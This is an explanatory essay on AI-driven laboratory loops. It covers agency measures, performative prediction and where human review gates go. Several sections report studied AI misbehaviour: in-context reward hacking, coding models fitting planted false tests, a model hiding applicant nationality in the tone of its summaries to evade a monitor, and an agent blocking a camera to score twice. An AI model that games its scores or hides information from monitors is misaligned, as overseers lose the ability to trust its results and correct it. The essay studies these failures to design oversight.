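A bandit algorithm passes the tests by itself, even if it only chooses the colour of a button on a website. Such an algorithm is harmless because its options and knowledge are limited. Neither the tests nor the MEG score measures danger. A thermostat that decides every minute whether to heat could score as much as 364,000 over a year, compared with 13.2 for the solvent loop. The right response to this objection is to accept that "agent" covers some very dull machines, and to look separately at what a particular agent could do.

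The loop can be an agent even if the person who wrote "maximise yield" is one too. This answers another objection, that the person is the real agent and the loop is only their tool. The reversal test can show that the two adapt to different changes. If toluene becomes the better solvent overnight, the loop switches to it while the person is asleep. If the product becomes worthless, the loop keeps making it until the person changes the objective.

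Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as an agent depends on which variables the model includes. In their example, if a model includes a thermometer, its blueprint and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is its goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. Similarly, a model that omits the laboratory software could attribute all the loop's choices to the person who started it.

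### The dispute over a sharp line

In an online discussion of Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI paper, one commenter objected to its "overly sharp distinction between agentic and non-agentic systems". The commenter gave the example of an AI that classifies chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player once somebody labels its outputs as moves, without any change to the model. Similarly, the selection rule in a laboratory loop turns a predictor's forecasts into choices of experiments.

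Another participant replied that some ways of building AI are much more likely to produce a dangerous agent than others. The risk increases if training rewards outcomes in the world, over long periods and with tight feedback. A system trained for years on a company's share price is at one extreme, and a system whose training score depends only on its outputs is at the other. The critic agreed that there is a spectrum and that Bengio and colleagues' proposals probably move away from agency, but still thought people could easily build an agent from an oracle by accident.

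A third view in the discussion, that the system is an agent if anyone plans to run the experiments it suggests, goes too far. As one reply pointed out, an agent selects outputs for what they will cause, so it must consider how people will respond. An oracle's answers, by contrast, depend only on a standard such as truth.

In the solvent example, if the laboratory starts running the solvent with the lower forecast, an honest predictor doesn't change its forecasts to compensate, and the yields suffer. But suppose ethanol is better and a technician swaps the bottles. The loop requests ethanol and gets a yield of 30, then requests toluene and gets 60, because that bottle contains ethanol. The loop has compensated for the swap even though the predictor inside it only answers questions. The same reply accepted that an oracle in a feedback loop could become dangerously agentic.

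Among the formal approaches, Kenton and colleagues classify a system as either an agent or not, while MacDermott and colleagues defend a measure that comes in degrees. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents as Orseau and colleagues assume. It treats the intentional stance as optional and allows many interpretations of the same system as an agent. The titles of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) suggest similar doubts.

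A sharp line between agents and non-agents therefore seems hard to defend, but the tests are still useful. Once we specify the options, the outcome and the number of rounds, the solvent loop adapts only when it has its results, whether or not we call it an agent.

### What raises the degree

A wider choice of experiments raises the highest MEG score a loop can reach. Over 20 rounds, the maximum is 13.9 with two solvents to choose from and 138 with 1,000 possible recipes. The loop gets close to that maximum only if good recipes are rare and it finds them reliably. In MacDermott and colleagues' tests of optimal policies on a small grid, extending the goal region from one square to three along two edges lowered the score for reaching it from 37.8 to 16.8, because success was then weaker evidence of a goal.

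More rounds allow a loop to recover from a bad start. With the reversed chemistry, the solvent loop's average yield is 45 per cent over two rounds, 58.5 over 20 and 59.7 over 100. As the campaign gets longer, the average depends less on the predictor's initial mistake and more on the objective.

A loop with a better world model can adapt faster and to more kinds of change. When the chemistry reversed after round 10, the simple predictor took until round 22 to respond. A predictor with knowledge of chemistry would probably flag the first yield of 30 from a solvent that had given 60 ten times, and could suggest checking the bottle. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) argues that a system must learn a good deal about cause and effect to adapt well to many different disruptions. In one of its examples, a doctor changes treatments as the causes of disease change, and an outsider who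 observes enough of these changes can approximately reconstruct how the diseases and their causes are related.

An information-seeking loop can fail a reversal test because its model is too narrow. In the earlier example with theories A and B, suppose the instrument for test 1 breaks and returns random results. Neither theory allows for this, so the information rule keeps selecting test 1. If the list of theories included one in which the instrument was broken, the loop could learn to stop selecting test 1.

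The objective determines which changes the loop responds to. For example, swapping success and failure changed the yield rule's choices but not the information rule's. An objective over outcomes also keeps the loop steering for longer. Once the solvent loop has identified the better solvent, an information rule has nothing more to gain from testing either one, but the yield rule keeps choosing the better solvent until the campaign ends.

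## Outcomes the loop can favour though no query asks for them

The solvent loop pursues high yields because somebody wrote that aim into its selection rule. A loop can also push the world towards outcomes that aren't in any question or rule. This can happen when the score leaves out something that matters, when a forecast changes how people treat the thing it describes, when an unlucky early result keeps the loop away from a good option, or when a faulty reading looks like a success. All of these can occur while the predictor's weights stay fixed. Training on the results, or choosing between models by their results, adds the risk that the predictor itself may come to favour a world that is easier to predict.

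### Higher scores and worse results

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Researchers first studied it in training, where it changes a model's weights. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes this from reward hacking during use (also called in-context reward hacking), when the weights stay fixed and the model adapts to feedback in its input.

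*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) reported an early case in which a language model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and the tweets also became more toxic. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that this result relied on simulated people. Toxicity was a side effect that the score ignored. The loop would presumably have made the tweets politer if politeness had earned more engagement, so it didn't favour toxicity in the sense of the reversal test. A laboratory loop could produce a similar side effect. If yields rise with the amount of a toxic solvent and the record contains only yields, each round's recipe could use a little more of the solvent.

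In their own experiment, Pan and colleagues found that even the quality the score was meant to measure can fall. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote the essay in response. They repeated this with different amounts of history in each copy's input, which gave 92 series of essays per model. They also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays using the same rubric. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw more than one essay from the same series.

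With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which was given one essay at a time and had no part in the rewriting, stayed close to the human scores. So the model could judge essays reasonably well, and the inflation came from the loop. The inflation appeared when the judge and the writer were given the same number of earlier rounds, and became statistically insignificant when they were given different numbers. It was milder with GPT-4, which Pan and colleagues took as a hint that stronger models might be less susceptible.

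Newer models still have a related weakness. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 184 programming problems in which they had swapped the expected answers of two visible tests, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model received one failed test and could revise its program. The share of correct programs fell over the rounds for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Claude had kept improving on the original problems. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest test and then change it back when a valid test appeared, while Claude's errors more often accumulated.

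The models seldom cheated in obvious ways, such as hard-coding the expected answer. For most of them, the most common error was to reject their earlier interpretation of the problem and solve a different problem instead, which accounted for 40 to 70 per cent of errors. In a laboratory notebook, this would look like a scientist revising a hypothesis in response to new data.

A made-up example shows how selection alone can cause reward hacking. Suppose a laboratory estimates protein yields from how brightly each mixture glows, as in the GPT-5 campaign. One mixture in 100 contains an ingredient that glows by itself. It makes no protein, but the instrument reads 100. The other mixtures have yields spread evenly between 0 and 90, and the instrument reads them correctly. If the loop measures n mixtures and keeps the brightest, its average true yield is 0.99ⁿ × 90n/(n + 1):

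| Mixtures measured | Average true yield of the brightest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 10 | 74 |
| 100 | 33 |
| 300 | 4 |

Searching helps at first, because the loop finds better mixtures before it finds the false one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select outputs by an imperfect score, and proposes an algorithm that sets the strength of selection to avoid the fall. In the example, the peak comes at around ten mixtures, but you can find it only if you know some true yields.

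This is worse in a closed loop than in a single large batch, because the reading of 100 enters the record and the predictor may then propose similar mixtures. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes score exploitation through weights, through selection among outputs, and through changes to a persistent prompt. A frozen experiment loop can exploit the score through selection and through the record, which acts as a persistent prompt. The paper also argues that you can't rank methods by how far they move a model from its usual behaviour, because it also matters where the scoring defect lies.

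Training can increase or reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues counted 229 cases of reward hacking in a small model, Qwen3 8B, and 855 after they had trained it to write code over several rounds. When they added examples with false test results to the training, the count fell to 85. The trained model's success rate dropped from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent over the rounds without those examples, but rose by 2.8 points to 50.5 per cent with them. The model trained on the added examples did slightly worse on a separate set of problems, apparently because it had become more reluctant to act on feedback. GPT-5 counted the cases, and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 that they had classified by hand.

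Another remedy is to keep some of the evidence out of the loop. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists decoupled feedback among the ways to prevent contaminated reward signals, and Wahi calls for evidence of quality independent of the score. In the protein example, a technician could weigh the protein from a few of the brightest mixtures and keep the weights out of the record. This would expose the glowing ingredient, but the loop would keep selecting it until somebody changed the score or stopped the campaign.

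### Forecasts that come true when announced

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer will default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

They describe the effect with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if:

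θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Here ℓ is the prediction error and Z is an observation. The data come from the world that θ* helped to produce, and no other model fits those data better. Retraining on the new data returns the same model, so a stable model is a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, but the forecast affects the coin, which lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. If θ starts at 0, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, so retraining sets θ to 0.2. The coin then lands heads 74 per cent of the time, so the next retraining sets θ to 0.24. With further retraining, θ settles at 0.25, where the forecast and the true probability are both 75 per cent.

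Another model has a lower error, however. If θ is one third, the forecast is 83 per cent and the coin lands heads 77 per cent of the time. This forecast is too high, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable.

The coin has only one stable point, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that there can be several. Suppose a laboratory asks for the probability that a new synthesis route will work. If the answer is 50 per cent or more, the route gets fresh reagents and an experienced chemist, and works 80 per cent of the time. If the answer is lower, the route gets old reagents and whatever time is left over, and works 5 per cent of the time. The predictor would therefore be correct whether it answered 80 per cent or 5 per cent.

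Either answer would be honest, so honesty can't be used to choose between them. Training that rewarded accuracy after the announcement would favour the answer of 5 per cent, because its average squared error is 0.0475, compared with 0.16 for the answer of 80 per cent. It would therefore favour the failed route, which nobody would want.

If the laboratory instead gave its best chemist to the routes it expected to fail, those routes would work and the others would fail, so no prediction would come true. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case with no stable point and gives a condition, εβ/γ < 1, that guarantees exactly one. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β how quickly the slope of the error can change, and γ how sharply the error curves around its minimum. The laboratory does not meet the condition because its treatment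 of a route changes abruptly at 50 per cent.

In a closed loop, the effect can build up. A forecast of 5 per cent leads to a failure, the failure enters the record, and the predictor then gives a low forecast for the next similar route. A later overview, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers because the data people see there don't contradict the model.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that using a model can harm patients even when its predictions are accurate. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the patients predicted to live longest. Suppose that when everyone receives it, 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 per cent of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. The hospital then stops treating the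 second group. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so survival in that group falls to, say, 30 per cent. The survival gap between the two groups has doubled, so the model now separates them better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues support this with proofs and simulations, not with real patients. They also prove, for their simplified setting, that a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after its introduction has changed nothing. In the example, the model forecasts 50 per cent survival but only 30 per cent survive, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would expose the harm. Checking only the ranking would miss it, which matters for loops that only rank their candidates.

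Molecules don't respond to forecasts, so performative prediction in a laboratory has to work through how samples are handled. People might take more care with promising samples, or software might give them more repeats or run them first, while the reagents are fresh. A robot that treats every well the same way prevents most of these differences. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction, and its main examples concern people, such as hospital patients and borrowers. The synthesis example is hypothetical.

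### When training rewards a more predictable world

With frozen weights, the loop ends up at either 80 or 5 per cent, depending on the predictor's first forecast. Nothing in the loop searches for the answer that makes the predictor look most accurate. Training on the consequences of predictions can introduce such a search, but doesn't always.

An algorithm can improve its accuracy by predicting better, or by changing its future inputs so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when algorithms learn to do the second. They say that an incentive to change the inputs is present if doing so would improve performance, and hidden if the algorithm would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training.

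In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best immediate forecast for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the error due to the other number's variance one step later. If that variance is 1, the forecast lowers the total error over the two steps by about 0.75, even though it makes the current error worse.

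Learners trained in the ordinary way, by correcting each error as it comes, passed the test by predicting zero. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with altered copies of the best 20 per cent. Learners then often failed the test, although the measure of error had not changed. Those that happened to predict above 0.5 had lower errors later, so the outer loop copied them.

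The same thing happened in a simulated news recommendation service. Recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. The simulation had this influence built in, so it shows how training can exploit the influence but doesn't measure how common the influence is in real services.

Freezing the weights during a campaign doesn't remove this risk if somebody chooses between models afterwards. A laboratory might run five versions of a predictor for a month and keep the one with the most accurate forecasts. That choice is an outer loop like the one in the experiment, and it favours any version that happens to steer the laboratory towards dull, predictable reactions.

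Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it doesn't benefit from changes it made earlier. Swapping worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Laboratories could try something similar by scoring each version on experiments that another version chose.

LawZero's remedy, consequence invariance, applies to the training itself. Fornasiere and colleagues require that neither the estimator nor any update to it depend on anyone's preferences about the effects of its predictions. This rules out both ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and training for expected future accuracy. Population-based training would also fail the requirement, because it keeps or discards learners based on later errors.

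### Results from a selected sample

The selection rule picked the experiments in the record, so they are not a random sample of the possible ones. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same problem in lending. If a bank uses a model to approve loans, its later data cover only approved loans, and some groups of applicants may eventually disappear from the data.

Suppose a library has 900 ordinary recipes that yield 20 per cent and 100 promising ones that yield 60 per cent, so the average yield is 24 per cent. If the loop runs half its tests on the promising recipes, the average yield in the record is 40 per cent, which overstates the quality of the library.

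The standard correction weights each result by the recipe type's share of the library divided by its share of the tests. The promising recipes get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the ordinary ones get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 20, which is 24 again.

An ideal predictor wouldn't need this correction. If the selection rule uses only the record, and the predictor has the whole record and its hypotheses include the true theory, Bayes' rule gives correct probabilities however the experiments were chosen. Bias arises when someone takes simple averages, when the hypotheses leave out the true theory, or when the results become training data without information about how they were selected.

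Reweighting also can't recover results that the loop never collected. Suppose catalyst A always yields 50, while catalyst B yields 60 except when a clogged nozzle, in one test out of ten, cuts it to 20. B averages 56, so it is better. The loop tries each once and then uses whichever has the higher average so far, keeping B if they tie. In a tenth of campaigns, the nozzle clogs on B's first test and the loop never tries B again. The loop can also abandon B later, for example if the nozzle clogs on the second test after a good first one. If the campaigns continue indefinitely, a third of them abandon B for good.

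The results from A do not lead the loop to test B. GPT-4 got stuck in a similar way when choosing among the five buttons. The probability of testing B in these campaigns is now zero, so the correction, which divides by that probability, cannot be computed.

A laboratory can prevent this by choosing a small share of its experiments at random throughout the campaign. If it gives one round in 20 to a random choice between A and B, it keeps testing B, and B's average eventually recovers. However, this uses some rounds on recipes that look poor. The share also can't be too small, because results from rarely tested recipes get very large weights, and a single bad measurement can then distort the average.

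If the model's weights are fixed, the bias stays in the record, so a new campaign with an empty record starts without it. Retraining the model on the record can carry the bias into every later campaign that uses the model, including those in other laboratories.

### Readings that score well because they are wrong

The loop receives a reading, r, which may differ from the true result, y. A selection rule that favours high readings picks the experiment with the largest expected reading, Σ_r P(r | h_t, e) · r. Suppose one recipe yields 50 and the instrument reads 50, while another yields 30 but leaves a film on the detector that raises the reading to 80. An accurate predictor with no aim to deceive will forecast a reading of 80 for the second recipe, so the rule will select it despite its lower yield.

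One fix is to ask the predictor for the yield instead of the reading, which works if the predictor models the instrument well enough to account for the film. But the record contains only readings, and if readings and yields have always agreed in the training data, the predictor may not have learned to distinguish them.

A rule that scores experiments by expected information gain is less prone to some of these errors. Take test 1 from the earlier example, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time under theory A and 10 per cent under theory B. Suppose the instrument sticks and always reports success. If the predictor accounts for the fault, the test's expected gain is zero, because the reading can't vary. Otherwise the test keeps its usual score of 0.53 bits, so the rule ranks it no higher than it would with a working instrument.

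The broken instrument does gain an advantage if the rule scores instruments by how much information their past tests seem to have provided. Three false successes raise the probability of theory A from 50 to 99.9 per cent, an apparent gain of 0.98 bits. Three tests with a working instrument gain 0.86 bits on average, because real results sometimes conflict. A rule that selected the instruments with the highest past gains would therefore select the stuck one, and the probability assigned to theory A would become high even if theory B were true.

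The experiment generator that Bengio and colleagues propose avoids this particular problem because it scores experiments on simulated results before anyone runs them. They would also exclude experiments that tamper with the sources of information, and treat the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world it reasons about.

Published laboratory campaigns show some of what could lead a loop to favour a corrupted measurement, but they don't show a loop doing so. A-Lab's disputed identifications show that wrong readings can enter a record. GPT-5's override of a fixed buffer volume shows that a proposal can break the conditions a measurement relies on, though Smith and colleagues report no evidence that it raised the reading. The agents in Albert tried to gain information with little effort by reading old logs instead of running new experiments, but they were in simulated worlds. The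 best direct evidence is still Chen and colleagues' programming experiment, where frozen models followed false results that the researchers had planted.

### Which remedies cover the whole loop

Counterfactual queries are meant to stop a predictor from choosing answers for their effects. The laboratory asks how likely a route would be to work if software deleted the answer before anyone read it, rather than whether the route will work. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle, software occasionally does erase an answer at random before anyone reads it, and training uses only those cases.

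This gives the synthesis question a single correct answer, so the predictor can no longer choose between two self-fulfilling answers. Suppose the route works 40 per cent of the time with ordinary care, and the predictor answers 40 per cent. The laboratory still reads the answer, sees that it is below 50 per cent, and gives the route old reagents and little time. The route then works 5 per cent of the time. The answer has still affected the result, and the failures still go into the record for the next round.

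The remedy doesn't change the solvent loop's behaviour. The yield of a reaction in ethanol doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the forecast, so the counterfactual answer is the same as the ordinary one. The loop makes the same 20 choices and finds the better solvent under either chemistry. Although the predictor gives each answer as if it had no influence, the answers together still direct the laboratory's choice of experiments.

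Extending the assumption to the whole campaign means supposing that nobody ever used any of the predictor's answers. This is hard to reconcile with the record, which lists experiments that closely follow those answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that if a hypothetical contradicts the data outright, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could count as correct. A consistent alternative is to suppose that the experiments were chosen by coin toss. For the solvents, this gives the same forecasts again, because the yields don't depend on how the experiments were chosen.

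Fornasiere and colleagues suggest using a different kind of counterfactual question in training, namely how likely an event would be if the predictor gave the answer q, for several values of q. They say that how to answer such questions accurately is an open problem. If several answers would come true, they suggest choosing between them without considering the consequences, for example by taking the least certain one. In the synthesis example, that would be 80 per cent.

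However, these answers also show what each announcement would cause, and the surrounding software can use that information. If its selection rule maximises success, it could announce 80 per cent because that leads to more working routes. People might welcome that in this example, but the software would be choosing its announcements to influence the staff, using answers from a predictor that has no such aim.

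Consequence invariance likewise constrains only the predictor. A campaign with frozen weights has no updates, so it automatically satisfies the rule against updates that depend on consequences. The solvent loop still adapts, because the results return through the record and the selection rule favours higher yields. The property does offer some assurance that the predictor won't add its own preference to the selection rule's.

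Random deletion could help the loop if it also applied to the choice of experiments. In one round out of 20, say, software could discard the predictor's answer and pick an experiment at random. Those rounds would provide training data that the predictor's answers had not influenced, and would serve as the random sample that prevents the loop from abandoning catalyst B. The predictor's answers would still steer the loop in the other 19 rounds.

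Excluding interference from the permitted experiments acts on the whole loop, because it limits what the selection rule can choose in every round, whatever the record contains. But somebody has to recognise the interference in advance. Smith and colleagues blocked the buffer override only after a flawed plate had run, and in the protein example, the list of forbidden ingredients would need to include one that nobody yet knows can glow.

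## Where human review must sit to break the loop

GPT-5's buffer override reached the robots because the schema did not yet forbid it. A person who checked that plate beforehand might have stopped it. A review gate, where nothing passes until a person or a checking system approves it, can be placed at several points in the loop.

A review gate can stop a bad experiment without breaking the loop. The loop breaks only if earlier results no longer influence later experiments through the model and the selection rule. Researchers can check this by running the reversal test with the reviewer in place, swapping the yields of ethanol and toluene to see whether the campaign still moves to whichever solvent has the higher yield.

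| What a person does | What they see | What still passes from round to round |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the objective and selection rule before the start | The question, the rule and the permitted experiments | Every proposal and every result |
| Approves each experiment before it runs | One proposal at a time | Every result, and refusals if the software records them |
| Approves each result before it returns | One reading at a time | Approved results, and sometimes the fact that one is missing |
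| Reviews the whole campaign at intervals | The record so far | Everything until the next review, and the record after it |
| Chooses each experiment, using the model for forecasts | Forecasts for the options | Every result, through the forecasts |

### Approval before the campaign starts

A reviewer who reads the question, the rule and the list of permitted experiments can catch a reversed sign or a drawback that the score leaves out. These errors are harder to catch later, because a single experiment often looks the same whatever its purpose. The reviewer can also remove an experiment from the list, which keeps it out of every round.

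Once the campaign starts, every experiment the selection rule chooses goes ahead. The reviewer has approved this rule, which maps records to experiments, without seeing what it would choose for most records. Even a short campaign can have trillions of possible records, so nobody can check them all. The rule may also be somewhere the reviewer didn't look, such as a prompt or the weights of a trained experiment generator.

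### Approving experiments one at a time

The obvious place for human review is between the choice of an experiment and the robot that runs it. On a common-sense view, review at this point blocks harmful experiments but does not break the loop.

The claim about the loop holds, at least for the solvents. Both solvents are safe, so a careful reviewer reads all 20 proposals, approves them and changes nothing. The loop still moves to toluene, even with the chemistry reversed.

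We can measure how much each part of the loop narrows the options in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of options before a choice divided by the number after it. Picking one of 1,000 candidates is about 10 bits. A review gate that passes 95 per cent of proposals contributes log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits. Over 100 rounds, the model and its rule account for about 1,000 bits and the gate for about 7. To match the model, a reviewer would have to refuse 999 of every 1,000 proposals, and would then be running the campaign.

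Bits count options, though, regardless of how much each one matters. Refusing one lethal recipe out of 1,000 removes only 0.0014 bits but could save a life. The small number means that the campaign's direction comes from somewhere else, but it is not a reason to go without the gate.

The gate's ability to block harm is less certain. Suppose the reviewer accepts a 1 per cent risk of an accident in each experiment. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 100 experiments is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To keep the risk for the whole campaign at 1 per cent, the reviewer could accept only about 0.01 per cent per experiment. For a campaign with as many mixtures as Ginkgo's main series, the limit would be about one in 2.9 million. If instead all the risk comes from one hidden flaw that would cause an accident in every experiment or in none, the risk for the whole campaign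 stays near 1 per cent.

The loop's selection can make a reviewer's errors much more likely to let a dangerous experiment through. Suppose 10 recipes out of 1,000 are dangerous and the reviewer wrongly approves each with a probability of 10 per cent. Someone who picked approved recipes at random would run a dangerous one about once in 1,000 rounds. But if those ten also have the highest forecast yields, perhaps because a very reactive ingredient causes both the danger and the high forecasts, the loop proposes them first. The chance that the reviewer approves at least one is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

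The software also has to handle refusals. A deterministic predictor given an unchanged record will make the same proposal again, so the campaign stalls unless the software adds the refusal to the record or removes the recipe from the list. If the software records refusals, the model can learn what this reviewer approves. A language model that has to justify its proposals might then get better at justifying them without proposing better experiments, much as the judge's scores in Pan and colleagues' essay loop rose while the human scores did not.

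Human review blocks only the harm that a reviewer can recognise in a single proposal, and a strict enough reviewer takes over steering the experiments.

### Approving results before they return

A gate on results affects the loop more, because the search depends on those results. If the reviewer holds back every result, the solvent loop stays with ethanol under either chemistry, so the loop is open. Checking readings for errors before passing them on is a good way to catch a glowing ingredient or a misidentified powder, but it leaves the loop closed and probably improves the search.

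Passing on less detail about each result does surprisingly little to break the loop. The crystal search used ten yes-or-no answers to find one position among 1,024, so a reviewer who replaced every reading with "worked" or "failed" could still let through enough information for a search.

Withholding some results can cause a different problem. Suppose a reviewer withholds any yield below 40 per cent as a probable fault. With the chemistry reversed, ethanol yields 30 per cent, the record stays empty, and the loop runs ethanol for all 20 rounds. If the software records that a result is missing, a good predictor may infer that the yield was low, so the information gets through the review anyway.

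### Reviewing the campaign at intervals

Between reviews, the campaign is an ordinary closed loop. The solvent loop can switch to toluene after one bad result, so a reviewer who arrives after round 10 finds the solvent already chosen.

However, this reviewer can see things that no single proposal shows. Suppose every recipe uses 3 per cent more of a toxic solvent than the one before. Someone who compares each recipe only with the last will approve them all, even though the amount more than quadruples after 50 steps. A plot of the whole record would make the increase obvious. It would also show an option that the loop dropped after one unlucky result, like catalyst B.

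If the reviewer signs off and the campaign continues with the same record, the steering continues. The reviewer can break the loop by ending the campaign or by clearing the record before every round, including any notebook in which the model has left plans for later.

### A person who chooses from the model's shortlist

In the last arrangement, the model only forecasts, and a person decides which experiments to run in place of the selection rule. The results still return to the model and improve its forecasts, but if the person really chooses, that person sets the campaign's direction.

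In practice, nobody reads 1,000 forecasts, so software sorts them and shows a person the best five. Cutting 1,000 candidates to five takes 7.6 bits of selection, and picking one of the five takes another 2.3. If the person takes the top suggestion nine times out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other four, each choice contributes only about 0.7 bits.

Having a person pick from the model's shortlist is not enough alone to break the loop, because the person's choices may not affect the direction of the experiments. Suppose the yields of the 1,000 recipes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the model's forecasts are accurate. Always running the top recipe gives an average yield of 99.9, while picking at random from the top five gives 99.7. If the chemistry changed so that other recipes became the best, and the model learned this from the results, the shortlist would change too,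 and a person picking from it at random would follow the change.

The model has less influence if the person writes down five experiments before asking for a forecast of each. Even if they always choose the one with the best forecast, the model contributes at most 2.3 bits to the choice. The drawback is that the laboratory misses whatever the model would have found among the other 995 candidates.

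A laboratory could measure what its chemists add by having a chemist pick from the shortlist in some campaigns and having software pick from it at random in others. If both kinds of campaign reach the same results at the same speed, the chemists' choices are not steering the campaigns.

### People at the bench in the Scientist AI proposal

In the research cycle that Bengio and colleagues propose, humans run experiments that the experiment generator has already sampled. The cycle, as described, does not require humans to choose between experiments. The Scientist AI also screens the sampled experiments for dangerous or unethical ones.

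Having people run the experiments by hand does improve safety. People are slow, which limits the number of rounds, and a chemist can refuse to run a mixture that looks wrong. *Safe-SDL*, a 2026 framework for laboratory safety discussed below, gives the example of a trained chemist who recognises the signs of a runaway reaction and steps in. But these safeguards amount to approving experiments one at a time, which leaves the loop closed.

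To break the loop, the humans would have to choose the experiments themselves or keep the results out of the model's next input. The research cycle adds new observations to the data set. If the model is retrained on them, someone can examine each new version before using it, which amounts to periodic review at long intervals. Bengio and colleagues would have a stronger case for calling the cycle non-agentic if they explicitly gave the humans one of these jobs.

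### Approval by foresight

A reviewer can approve a step because they expect it to help, or because of what it achieved. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes a large difference when approval is the reward in training. MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

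Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the total of the present reward and all later ones:

r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA drops everything after the first term and adds an approval:

r_i + a_i

The approval a_i is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what it leads to.

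MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through several undesired steps, at least two of which are necessary and neither enough alone. In ordinary training, the first step gets credit for what the later ones achieve, so training can find the combination even if no person understands it. With MONA, the first step gets credit only if the overseer sees why it is useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a causal model of the two methods, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer at the current step.

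In one of the three settings used to test MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of good ones. This pattern appeared across ten training runs per method.

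Another setting used made-up loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always gave the right answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow gave it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's did not change.

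The monitor may have mattered less than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality.

In the third setting, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game after the first box unless the agent blocks its view, which lets it score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original team's released reference runs. Ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

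Those MONA runs used a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best of these runs also had no camera-blocking, but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to undertraining. The runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so we can't infer much from them about how good a learned overseer could be.

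Farquhar and colleagues tested a case directly relevant to reviewers who look at outcomes. In the loan setting, they replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run. A frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval. The hidden signal came back, as the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model.

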